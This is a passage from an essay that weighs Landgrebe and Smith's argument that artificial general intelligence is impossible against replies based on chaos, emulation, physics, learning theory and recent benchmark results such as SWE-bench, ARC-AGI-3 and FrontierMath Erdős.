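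This bears on what Rapaport considers the closest thing in the book to a proof. Landgrebe and Smith write there that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". Approximations of the logistic map do deviate exponentially, which prevents accurate long-term forecasts but doesn't prevent anyone from building a system that behaves in the same way.

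The logistic map shows that chaos alone is no obstacle to building a system of a given kind, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to find the obstacle in the other six properties. It can't show that anyone can model a brain, because it is far simpler than one. Its rule never changes, its range of possible states is fixed, and it is ergodic.

### No known model and no possible model

Landgrebe and Smith support the claim that complex systems have no adequate model mainly by arguing that each existing kind of mathematical model fails. One of their main examples is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, which they count among the simplest complex systems. They say that two 1941 papers by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, but that researchers later gave up these hopes.

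Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith conflate two claims. The first, which he calls the "epistemic cannot", is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The second, the "logical cannot", is that no such method could exist. Their conclusion that AGI will never be possible needs the second claim, but he thinks their evidence supports only the first. For instance, they write that language does not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that no "existing form of mathematics" can model the central nervous system.

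A proof of the logical version would have to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, as the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable does. A survey of existing methods can't do this, however thorough it is. Rapaport also doubts that their survey is complete. They say at one point that computers can handle three types of mathematical logic. He names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for some 40 years.

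Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will find new types of model. But they say that modelling complex systems would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that no such discovery would ever be made. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

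In a review of the book, the AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) calls it perhaps the strongest argument anyone has made against human-level AI, and he finds it very convincing that known mathematics can't describe the mind. But he objects that "never" is too strong, because someone may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require.

Landgrebe and Smith would be right to say that the mere possibility of new mathematics is weak evidence that it will arrive. But they have given a reason to be pessimistic about current methods, which seems far from establishing the kind of impossibility they claim.

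### How accurate the model has to be

An AGI also might not need such a good model. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that a machine can at best partially emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. But people rely on weather forecasts, so a partial emulation can still be useful.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that is to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers lack this reliability. He would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do, even if some of the accidents are of a new kind. Landgrebe and Smith also expect conversation programs to fail by answering an urgent cry for help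 with a routine question, or by missing a pun. Rapaport says that people under pressure make the first mistake and plenty of people make the second.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for perfection, and their definition supports them, since an "adequate" model only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. But this makes their task harder, because if the purpose is human-level performance, they have to show that every partial model falls short of it. The fact that complex systems have no complete and exact model doesn't establish this.

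In many cases a partial model is enough. Simon gives the example of two NASA missions. DART deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx brought back material from another. Nobody has an exact general solution for the motion of even three bodies under gravity, but approximations were good enough for both missions. Spaceflight is a favourable example, since gravity accounts for nearly all of the motion. Rapaport borrows another example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. The pilot of a hot-air balloon has no use for a description of every atom of gas in it, and would find one distracting.

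Rapaport goes further and suggests that intelligence may require leaving out detail. An animal that took in everything around it would be overwhelmed by mostly irrelevant detail and could not act. People manage with rough and incomplete ideas of the world, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't do the same. This is a plausible account of how people manage, but an engineer can't use it to work out which details are safe to leave out.

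### Coping with a complex world

Simon approaches the question from what people actually achieve. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, he reconstructs two arguments from Landgrebe and Smith's work, both of which conclude that brains are not computers. That is not quite the claim that AGI is impossible, but most of the same premises are at stake. He calls the first the coping argument:

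1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people cope if and only if their brains adequately and synoptically model some of the complex systems around them.
4. So brains are not computers.

Simon grants the first premise for the sake of discussion and asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the surrounding complex systems, then people don't cope, as hurricanes and stock market crashes show. If it means something less demanding, such as getting by reasonably well, then a brain could cope by computing with rough models, and the third premise is false. He points out in his review that computer models, though flawed, are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

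Landgrebe and Smith agree that this reconstruction is flawed, but they deny that it is their argument. They hold that people evolved to cope with surroundings full of overlapping complex systems, and that this ability is a large part of intelligence. Simon's dilemma still applies to that view. People cope without adequate models of the weather or the economy, so a machine wouldn't need those models to cope equally well.

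### Copying a type and copying a token

Simon calls his other reconstruction the emulation argument:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. The brain is one of them.
3. If the brain has no such model, nobody can emulate it on a computer faithfully enough for whole brain emulation.
4. If nobody can do that, the brain is not a computer.
5. So the brain is not a computer.

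He thinks that this argument confuses two meanings of "emulate". Philosophers distinguish a type, such as hurricanes in general, from a token, such as one particular hurricane. Emulating a token means reproducing that storm closely enough to predict where and when it will reach land, while emulating a type only means producing a storm with the general character of hurricanes. Meteorologists can emulate the type even when they can't emulate a token, much as a programmer can start a new run of the logistic map without being able to forecast an old one.

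If the argument is about types, Simon does not accept that a system cannot be emulated just because there is no adequate model of it. If it is about tokens, he accepts that inference but not the next one, that a system that cannot be emulated is not a computer, because nobody could reproduce the exact state of every electron in a particular laptop, but the laptop is still a computer.

The distinction matters even more for AGI. Engineers who want a generally intelligent machine don't have to reproduce any particular person. As Simon points out, they have to reproduce a type of system, one with human-level intelligence, which is not the same as a system as complex as a human. Rapaport finds a similar conflation in the book, where "brain" becomes "neurocognitive system" and then "intelligence", as though the three were the same thing. The brain also controls breathing and heartbeat, and it is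 an open question whether intelligence depends on everything else the brain does.

The argument is a stronger objection to a different ambition, surviving death by copying one's mind into a computer. That requires reproducing a particular mind, and a copy bound to drift away from the original may not be what the person wanted. Simon doesn't think even this objection is decisive, because people remain themselves through many changes.

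Simon's distinction shows a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the type, as Simon himself acknowledges. Hurricane modellers start from well-tested equations for moving air and water, but nobody has equally well-tested equations for intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith might fall back on a weaker claim, that a machine must be complex to be as intelligent as a person, even if it doesn't copy a human brain. Simon sees no clear reason to think that digital systems can't be complex. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to simple rules about their neighbours, and the resulting patterns can grow, move and collide in ways that are hard to predict. An artificial neural network changes its own weights throughout training, and the process often gets stuck in one of many possible end states, which makes it non-ergodic. If no software is complex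 enough, researchers can grow clusters of living brain cells in the laboratory.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program can only imitate some of the output of a complex system, and that producing similar output doesn't make the program complex. They may be right about how to use the word "complex". But if a program can behave like a complex system without being one, they need a separate argument that intelligence requires a system that is actually complex.

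### Building what nobody can model

Saba rejects the premise that engineers need a predictive model of a system before they can emulate it, at least when the system is software. The premise seems like common sense because nobody would drive over a bridge designed without calculations. His counterexample is a program in LISP, an old AI programming language, that rewrites itself while running. He says nobody can model the behaviour of such programs mathematically, because that would require solving the halting problem, yet anyone can write one and run it on an ordinary computer.

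The example needs care because the behaviour of many programs is easy to work out. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that the program's text is the programmer's model, but it isn't the kind their premise requires, which is one that lets someone predict what the system will do. The logistic map is a simpler example of the same point. Its rule is fully known and fits on one line, but nobody can forecast a run for long from a measured starting value.

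Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that people still didn't understand feathers but could fly. Trained neural networks are a closer example, since their builders often can't explain how they work. Landgrebe and Smith accept in their 2026 essay that large language models are computable partial models of a complex system, useful for tasks such as producing mostly correct syntax. The disagreement is then about how much more partial models can do, which is an empirical question.

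Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's essay on the book, notes that people build things they don't understand. It concludes that the book's arguments about complexity show that AI alignment (making sure that an AI system does what people want) is impossible, but not that AI itself is. If nobody can predict a complex system, nobody can formally guarantee that an intelligent one is safe.

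### Whether impossibility is a comfort

Landgrebe and Smith draw the opposite lesson, and their subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They argue that runaway growth of machine intelligence would require AGI, so if AGI is impossible, such growth is too. They also hold that machines will never have a will of their own. They expect the main challenge to be finding new work for people whose jobs machines take over, and they are confident that new occupations will appear.

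Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, agrees that AGI is impossible but does not find this reassuring. He suggests that the politicians of the last decade give reason to doubt that ruling the world requires general intelligence. He is more concerned, though, about how technology harms the people who use it. One such harm, which he calls the "degeneration effect", is that people lose skills they no longer practise.

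Fjelland takes two cases from the writer Nicholas Carr. On a flight to Buffalo, the autopilot switched itself off as the plane was losing lift, and the captain pulled the controls back when he should have pushed them forward. Everyone on board died. In 1995, the satellite antenna of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came out of position on the way from Bermuda to Boston. The crew trusted the navigation system for about thirty hours while the ship drifted off course and finally ran onto a sandbar. Fjelland expects something similar to happen to reading and writing as people hand them over to search engines and chatbots.

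Neither an autopilot nor a satellite receiver is close to general intelligence, so these harms would be just as real if Landgrebe and Smith's argument were sound. Rapaport similarly remarks in passing that a machine that couldn't understand a pun, and so failed their test for AGI, might still rule the world.

### The reply from physics

Another, more general reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical object, so if computers can simulate any physical object, they can simulate a brain.

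The reply builds on the Church-Turing thesis, named after the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. According to this thesis, any calculation that a person could do by following exact steps is one that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, could do too. That is a claim about procedures. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. As Landgrebe and Smith explain it, the principle is that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch showed that a classical Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The argument then has three steps:

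1. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. So, by the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate it as accurately as anyone likes.

In quantum mechanics, the law in the second step takes the following form for a system closed off from its surroundings:

state at time *t* = *U*(*t*) × starting state, where *U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*)

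Here *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of all the particles and how they interact, *i* is the square root of −1, and *ħ* is a constant of nature. Anyone who knew *H* and the starting state could in principle calculate every later state.

If the argument is sound, some possible program would behave just as a given person does. But the argument doesn't show how to find that program, and Leike and Hutter's proof likewise didn't show how to fill in the table of AIXI's choices.

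Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. The first is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that modern physics gives only very incomplete models of nature. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten also treats whether computers can emulate general intelligence as an open question. This objection is a fair reason not to treat the principle as proof that AGI is possible, but it isn't evidence that AGI is impossible.

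Landgrebe and Smith also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict the open environment around it. People have the same limits, and a simulated person who coped as well as the original would satisfy their definition of AGI.

Their main objection is that a simulation needs the Hamiltonian and the starting state, which nobody can obtain. They estimate that a brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, which the calculation would also have to include. If anything, this figure understates the practical difficulty, because an ordinary computer needs up to 2³⁰⁰ numbers to record the quantum state of just 300 particles that have two states each. That is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so solving this equation for a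 brain is not a feasible way to build an AGI.

But the objection weakens the original claim. Landgrebe and Smith now say that they do not consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once they are known. They argue that the equations, parameters and initial conditions are out of reach, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". They also do not think the human mind can create the mathematics needed. In the book, however, they had defined mathematical impossibility as not resulting from any shortcoming in the data or in human brains. Their 2026 position looks much more like Rapaport's epistemic "cannot".

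The objection also applies only to building a machine by copying a particular brain. Such a copy would need that brain's state at one moment, just as the exact starting number matters only for forecasting one run of the logistic map. Parents produce new intelligent beings without measuring the particles in anyone's brain. This doesn't prove that engineers could do the same, since parents don't engineer their children, but it shows that a new intelligent system can come into existence without anyone first recording the state of an old one. For engineers working on a design unlike the brain, the brain's 10²⁶ particles are an obstacle only if no such design can work, and the difficulty of measuring those particles is no reason to think that.

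## Whether learning from past data can cope with new situations

Landgrebe and Smith have a further argument that trained neural networks, whose design is unlike the brain's, can't become generally intelligent. A network learns from data that people have already collected, but the world keeps producing situations that the data don't cover. In their 2026 essay, they state this argument mathematically, starting from ergodicity.

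### One long run and many possible runs

The essay relies on a theorem about ergodic systems that the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931. For almost any starting state *x*, the average over one long run of such a system approaches the average over all possible runs:

[*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] / *n* → *E*[*f*] as *n* grows.

Here *T* is the rule that advances the system by one step, *f* is the quantity measured at each step, and *E*[*f*] is the average of *f* over all possible states, weighted by their probability. Anyone who watches one ergodic system for long enough will therefore learn its average behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water at rest, where over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle.

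As an example where the two averages differ, they use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The two multipliers average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round.

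Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three players out of four have lost money. After 100 rounds a few players have made enormous fortunes, which raise the average to about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Breaking even takes 56 wins, and only about one player in seven gets that many.

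Landgrebe and Smith warn that this example is too simple to represent real complex systems. It still poses a problem for their argument, because the gamble is easy to learn. Someone who recorded a few hundred rounds would notice two multipliers that come up about equally often, and could then work out everything in the last paragraph. Wealth is non-ergodic here, but the learner needs only the distribution of the multiplier, which is the same in every round.

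### Error on the test and error in the world

In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith used a spam filter to discuss how anyone knows that a trained system will keep working. The inputs are the sender, subject and text of each email, and the desired output is a person's decision to treat the email as spam or not. Training produces a huge equation that links the inputs to the output.

The error on a known set of *n* emails is the empirical risk:

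*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

The filter *f* classifies email *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* is the person's classification of it, and *ℓ* is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. A filter that gets 20 emails wrong out of 1,000 has an empirical risk of 0.02. The true risk *R*(*f*) is the average of *ℓ* over the whole distribution from which the emails come, including emails not yet sent. Engineers can measure only the empirical risk, although the true risk is what matters to users.

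Statisticians can calculate how far apart the two are likely to be. If a filter is tried on *n* emails that played no part in its training, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

probability that *R̂* and *R* differ by more than *ε* ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²).

With 1,000 emails, the chance of a gap of more than five percentage points is below 1.4%. This calculation assumes that the test emails and future emails are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If spammers change their tactics, the distribution shifts and the calculation no longer applies.

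Landgrebe and Smith reason from here roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems, so they are non-ergodic.
2. So the data that a machine meets in use will always come from a different distribution from its training data.
3. So a low error in training and testing gives no guarantee of good performance later.
4. So a machine that learns from data cannot acquire general intelligence.

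The third step is sound, and engineers worry about distribution shift for exactly this reason. The trouble is in the second and fourth steps.

One problem with the second step is that their formula is stronger than the words around it. The formula is *D*₁ ∪ *D*₀ ≠ *D*₀, where *D*₀ is the training distribution and *D*₁ is the later one. Taken literally, it means that some later cases fall outside the range of the training cases. The words mean only that the two distributions are not identical. If the same kinds of email arrived in different proportions, the distributions would differ, but the formula would be false.

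### Non-ergodic processes that are easy to learn

A process can be non-ergodic and still be learnable. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in that run will settle at 0.8 or 0.2, while the average over all possible runs is 0.5.

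Now suppose that the first ten tosses give eight heads. The probability of a particular sequence with eight heads and two tails is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² for the first kind of coin and 0.2⁸ × 0.8² for the second. Dividing one by the other gives

(0.8 / 0.2)⁶ = 4⁶ = 4,096.

Ten tosses were enough to give a learner who began with no preference odds of 4,096 to 1 that the coin favours heads. The learner should now put the chance of heads on the next toss at almost exactly 0.8. The learner didn't have to find out what the other kind of coin does over a long run, because that kind was not going to be tossed.

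Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic process. The seasons repeat, so a town's average temperature over several decades comes close to its long-run average. But a forecaster who had seen only July temperatures would do badly in January. The guarantee depends on whether the training data resemble the later data, which ergodicity alone does not ensure.

Landgrebe and Smith could make the much better objection that a fixed coin is nothing like a human conversation, and that the interesting case is one where somebody secretly swaps the coin. Suppose a learner is certain that the coin never changes and has seen 1,000 tosses of the coin that favours heads, with 800 heads and 200 tails. If someone now swaps it for the other kind, each tail cancels the evidence of one earlier head, so the learner will need about another 1,000 tosses to change its mind. A learner who expected occasional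 swaps would give recent tosses more weight and recover much sooner, but would be a little less accurate while the coin stayed the same.

So performance after a shift depends on what a learner assumes about change, and no amount of past data guarantees that the assumption is right. This doesn't prove that learning from past data must fail, since people also learn from the past without such a guarantee.

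Landgrebe and Smith think people are different. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. Few adults face a new situation without preparation in the ordinary sense, since they have decades of experience and a brain shaped by evolution. And a brain can respond adequately only if something about the new situation indicates what to do. If the world contains such clues, non-ergodicity can't be what prevents machines from using them. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that brains can use clues that no machine can, and for that they would have to rely on their claim that nobody can model a brain.

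### Guarantees that assume no distribution

Online learning, a branch of mathematics, drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. The learner makes a prediction, finds out whether it was right, and adjusts before making the next one. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth analysed a simple method of this kind in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994).

The learner starts with *N* strategies and gives each a weight of 1. In each round every strategy predicts yes or no, and the learner goes with the side that has more total weight. When the answer arrives, the learner halves the weight of every strategy that was wrong. A few lines of algebra limit the number of mistakes:

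- Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total.
- After *M* mistakes by the learner, the total weight is therefore at most *N* × (3/4)^*M*.
- If the best strategy has made *m* mistakes, its own weight is (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be less than that.
- So (1/2)^*m* ≤ *N* × (3/4)^*M*, which rearranges to *M* ≤ 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *N*).

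If the best of 1,024 strategies is wrong 20 times, the learner makes at most 72 mistakes, however many rounds there are. The proof doesn't use probability, so the bound holds even if the answers come from a non-ergodic process or from an opponent who wants the learner to fail.

Methods that pick a strategy at random, in proportion to suitable weights, do better. In the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi show that with *N* strategies and *T* rounds, such a method is expected to make at most √(*T* × ln *N* / 2) more mistakes than the best strategy. For 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, that is at most about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5 per hundred rounds. This limit per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

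These results show that some things can be proved about learning even if the future doesn't resemble the past. However, they only compare the learner with the best of a fixed set of strategies. If the best of the 100 strategies is wrong 45% of the time, the learner may be wrong 46.5% of the time, which is little better than guessing. In 1998, Mark Herbster and Warmuth extended the approach to compare the learner with the best sequence of strategies, which may switch between strategies as conditions change, but each switch adds to the permitted number of mistakes. The learner also has to find out the right answer after each round, which people often don't in real life.

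Someone has to choose the strategies, and that choice is the learner's inductive bias. A machine's ability to cope with an open world then depends on whether its strategies include good ones for the situations it will meet. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that they ever will, and the mathematics of online learning doesn't settle whether they are right.

### What a network can represent and what it can learn

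Defenders of neural networks sometimes also appeal to the universal approximation theorems. George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved the best-known versions in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within that margin of the function over the whole range. The defenders argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can produce it.

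The function *x*² between 0 and 1 shows how this works. A unit can act almost like a switch that turns on when the input passes some point, and adding up the outputs of many such units gives a staircase. About 100 units are enough for a staircase with 100 equally wide steps. The slope of *x*² is never more than 2 in this range, so *x*² rises by at most 0.02 across each step. If each step is set midway between the lowest and highest values of *x*² on that step, the staircase is never off by more than 0.01.

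Landgrebe and Smith argue that the theorem shows suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training on limited data will find them. They add that it covers a fixed function on a bounded range, while the range of real-world situations is open and keeps changing. The theorem also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt for non-ergodic processes.

They are right about the first two points, and the staircase illustrates the second. It fits excellently between 0 and 1, but past the last step it stays flat at about 0.99, so for an input of 2 the network gives 0.99 when the right answer is 4.

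The third point is weaker. A fixed function can produce changing behaviour if its input includes what has happened so far. The rule for guessing the kind of coin never changes, but its predictions do, because it takes all the earlier tosses as input. Legg and Hutter likewise defined an agent as a fixed rule that maps histories to actions. A language model whose weights no longer change can also respond to something new introduced a few lines earlier in the conversation. How well it does this has to be tested.

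### Why high scores may mislead

Landgrebe and Smith don't trust most benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that AI companies use to compare models. A large part of their essay is about these tests, and much of their criticism is well founded.

One of their main examples is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 real problems that programmers had reported in open-source Python projects. A model succeeds on a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. By February 2026, leading systems had solved almost 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. That month, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this subset. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions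 from memory.

Bad tests lower the score by marking good work as wrong, while contamination (test material in the training data) raises it by giving credit for memory. A model that has memorised the answers to 40% of the test and can solve half of the problems it hasn't seen will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. Nobody can work out the 50% from the 70% without knowing which answers the model had memorised.

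Xiang Deng and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro (2025) partly from private code to limit contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite scores of about 23% for leading models when it came out, compared with more than 70% for comparable models on the older test. They acknowledge that the gap is partly because the new tasks were longer and harder. OpenAI has since reported a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and then estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If both figures refer to the same tasks, at least a tenth of the tasks were broken but still passed, so the higher score is no more reliable than the lower one.

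Tests of expert knowledge have similar problems. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues (2024) hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith raise the same worry about MMLU-Pro, which Yubo Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a harder version of a popular knowledge test. They cite a 2026 review of 55 studies by Erfan Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who concluded that no method of detecting such contamination is reliable in all circumstances.

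Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical random error of ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high by chance.

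Landgrebe and Smith connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They say the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but don't show that it is impossible.

### The prediction about new material

They do, however, say what a good test would find. Its problems would be absent from the training data, its makers would keep renewing them, and companies would be unable to tune their models to it. On such a test, they predict, machines will fail, because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model handles.)

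Landgrebe and Smith made a related prediction in 2019, that human dialogue varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough data to train a machine to converse convincingly. Language models have since learned from text on the web to converse about almost any subject. The shortage of data turned out to matter much less than Landgrebe and Smith had suggested. Their claim was about dialogue "in its full generality", however, so a defender can still point to the contexts in which the models go wrong.

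The 2026 essay cites *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that the new prediction is already coming true. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on puzzles they could make larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the question didn't help.

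Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with an AI model listed as his co-author. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and a model that has to write out every move may run out of space. When he asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models could write one. He also pointed out that the puzzle about getting pairs of people across a river cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the original study had marked models as failing in those cases.

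Lack of space doesn't explain all the failures. The models also failed on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes only 1,023 moves and would have fitted. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments and let the models work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. Once the researchers had removed the impossible river puzzles, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

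The Tower of Hanoi results are therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 made mistakes in long, repetitive work. They give only weak support to Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, because the puzzle is an old textbook exercise whose solution appears all over the web, so the models did not fail for lack of training material.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the tests that Chollet began, comes much closer to what they ask for. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) describe a set of abstract, turn-based games. Nobody tells players the rules or the aim, so they have to experiment to work out what the actions do and what counts as success, then plan how to achieve it. The games draw only on "core knowledge", the basic understanding of the world that everyone is supposed to share, and people can solve all of them.

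The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, made 25 games public when the test launched in March 2026. It keeps others hidden so that it can say the games "can't be memorized". The best AI system at the launch scored 0.50%. If scores had stayed that low, they would have strongly supported Landgrebe and Smith.

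They didn't stay there for long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The table gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning.

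| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher figure because rival developers can't use the adapter. That is a good reason to use 62.7% when comparing companies, but it matters less for the question of novelty, since the adapter improves the model's memory of the game without telling it the rules. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

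ARC Prize also found that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. As Astra discovered the rules of each game, it wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. One would expect this from a system that works out how a new environment behaves, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can't handle sequences missing from their training data.

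Landgrebe and Smith could point out that the hidden games belong to the same family as the public ones, so a company could practise on the format without seeing the particular games. They could also point out that the rules of each game are fixed. Live Science reports the foundation's warning that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the foundation does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

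The first reply would apply to some extent to any test that someone could pass. *The Relativity of AGI* points out that no machine could master a completely unrestricted set of tasks, because the set would include versions of the halting problem. A test therefore has to restrict its tasks to some family, and generality means generality within that family. The sceptic can always say that the family was too narrow, but has to be willing to say which wider family would be enough.

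### Problems that nobody had solved

Another way to rule out memorised answers is to ask questions that nobody has answered. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he thought were hardest and most interesting, and *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, turns them into 68 conjectures for AI systems to prove or disprove. Each system has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

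Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two. It found a counterexample to one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but reaching five cost more than $220,000.

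Astra's low score of two out of 68 doesn't place it below human mathematicians, because specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems. The format also makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines.

Others have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The 17 include solutions from any source, so they are not one model's score. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows how many problems they tried or what it cost. This makes such results, though more impressive, harder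 to interpret than those of the fixed-budget run.

Earlier claims also call for caution. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes an OpenAI claim in which the model had only found an already published solution. This is less likely with the 68 conjectures, because no proof of any of them was known in August 2026, and Epoch AI says that the training data of every model it has tested predates the first solution.

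A new proof may still contain few new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. This is also true of human mathematicians' proofs. To test Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, a proof only needs to be absent from the training material, and Astra produced at least two such proofs under controlled conditions.

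Mathematics does suit machines in one way, because the rules of proof stay the same while someone works on a problem. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game also stay the same during play, but people in a conversation may change the subject, their aims or the meaning of a word. A closer test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument would change the rules partway through without warning, and would give people the same test to see how well they cope.

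## Two claimed proofs: Gödel's theorem and intractable learning

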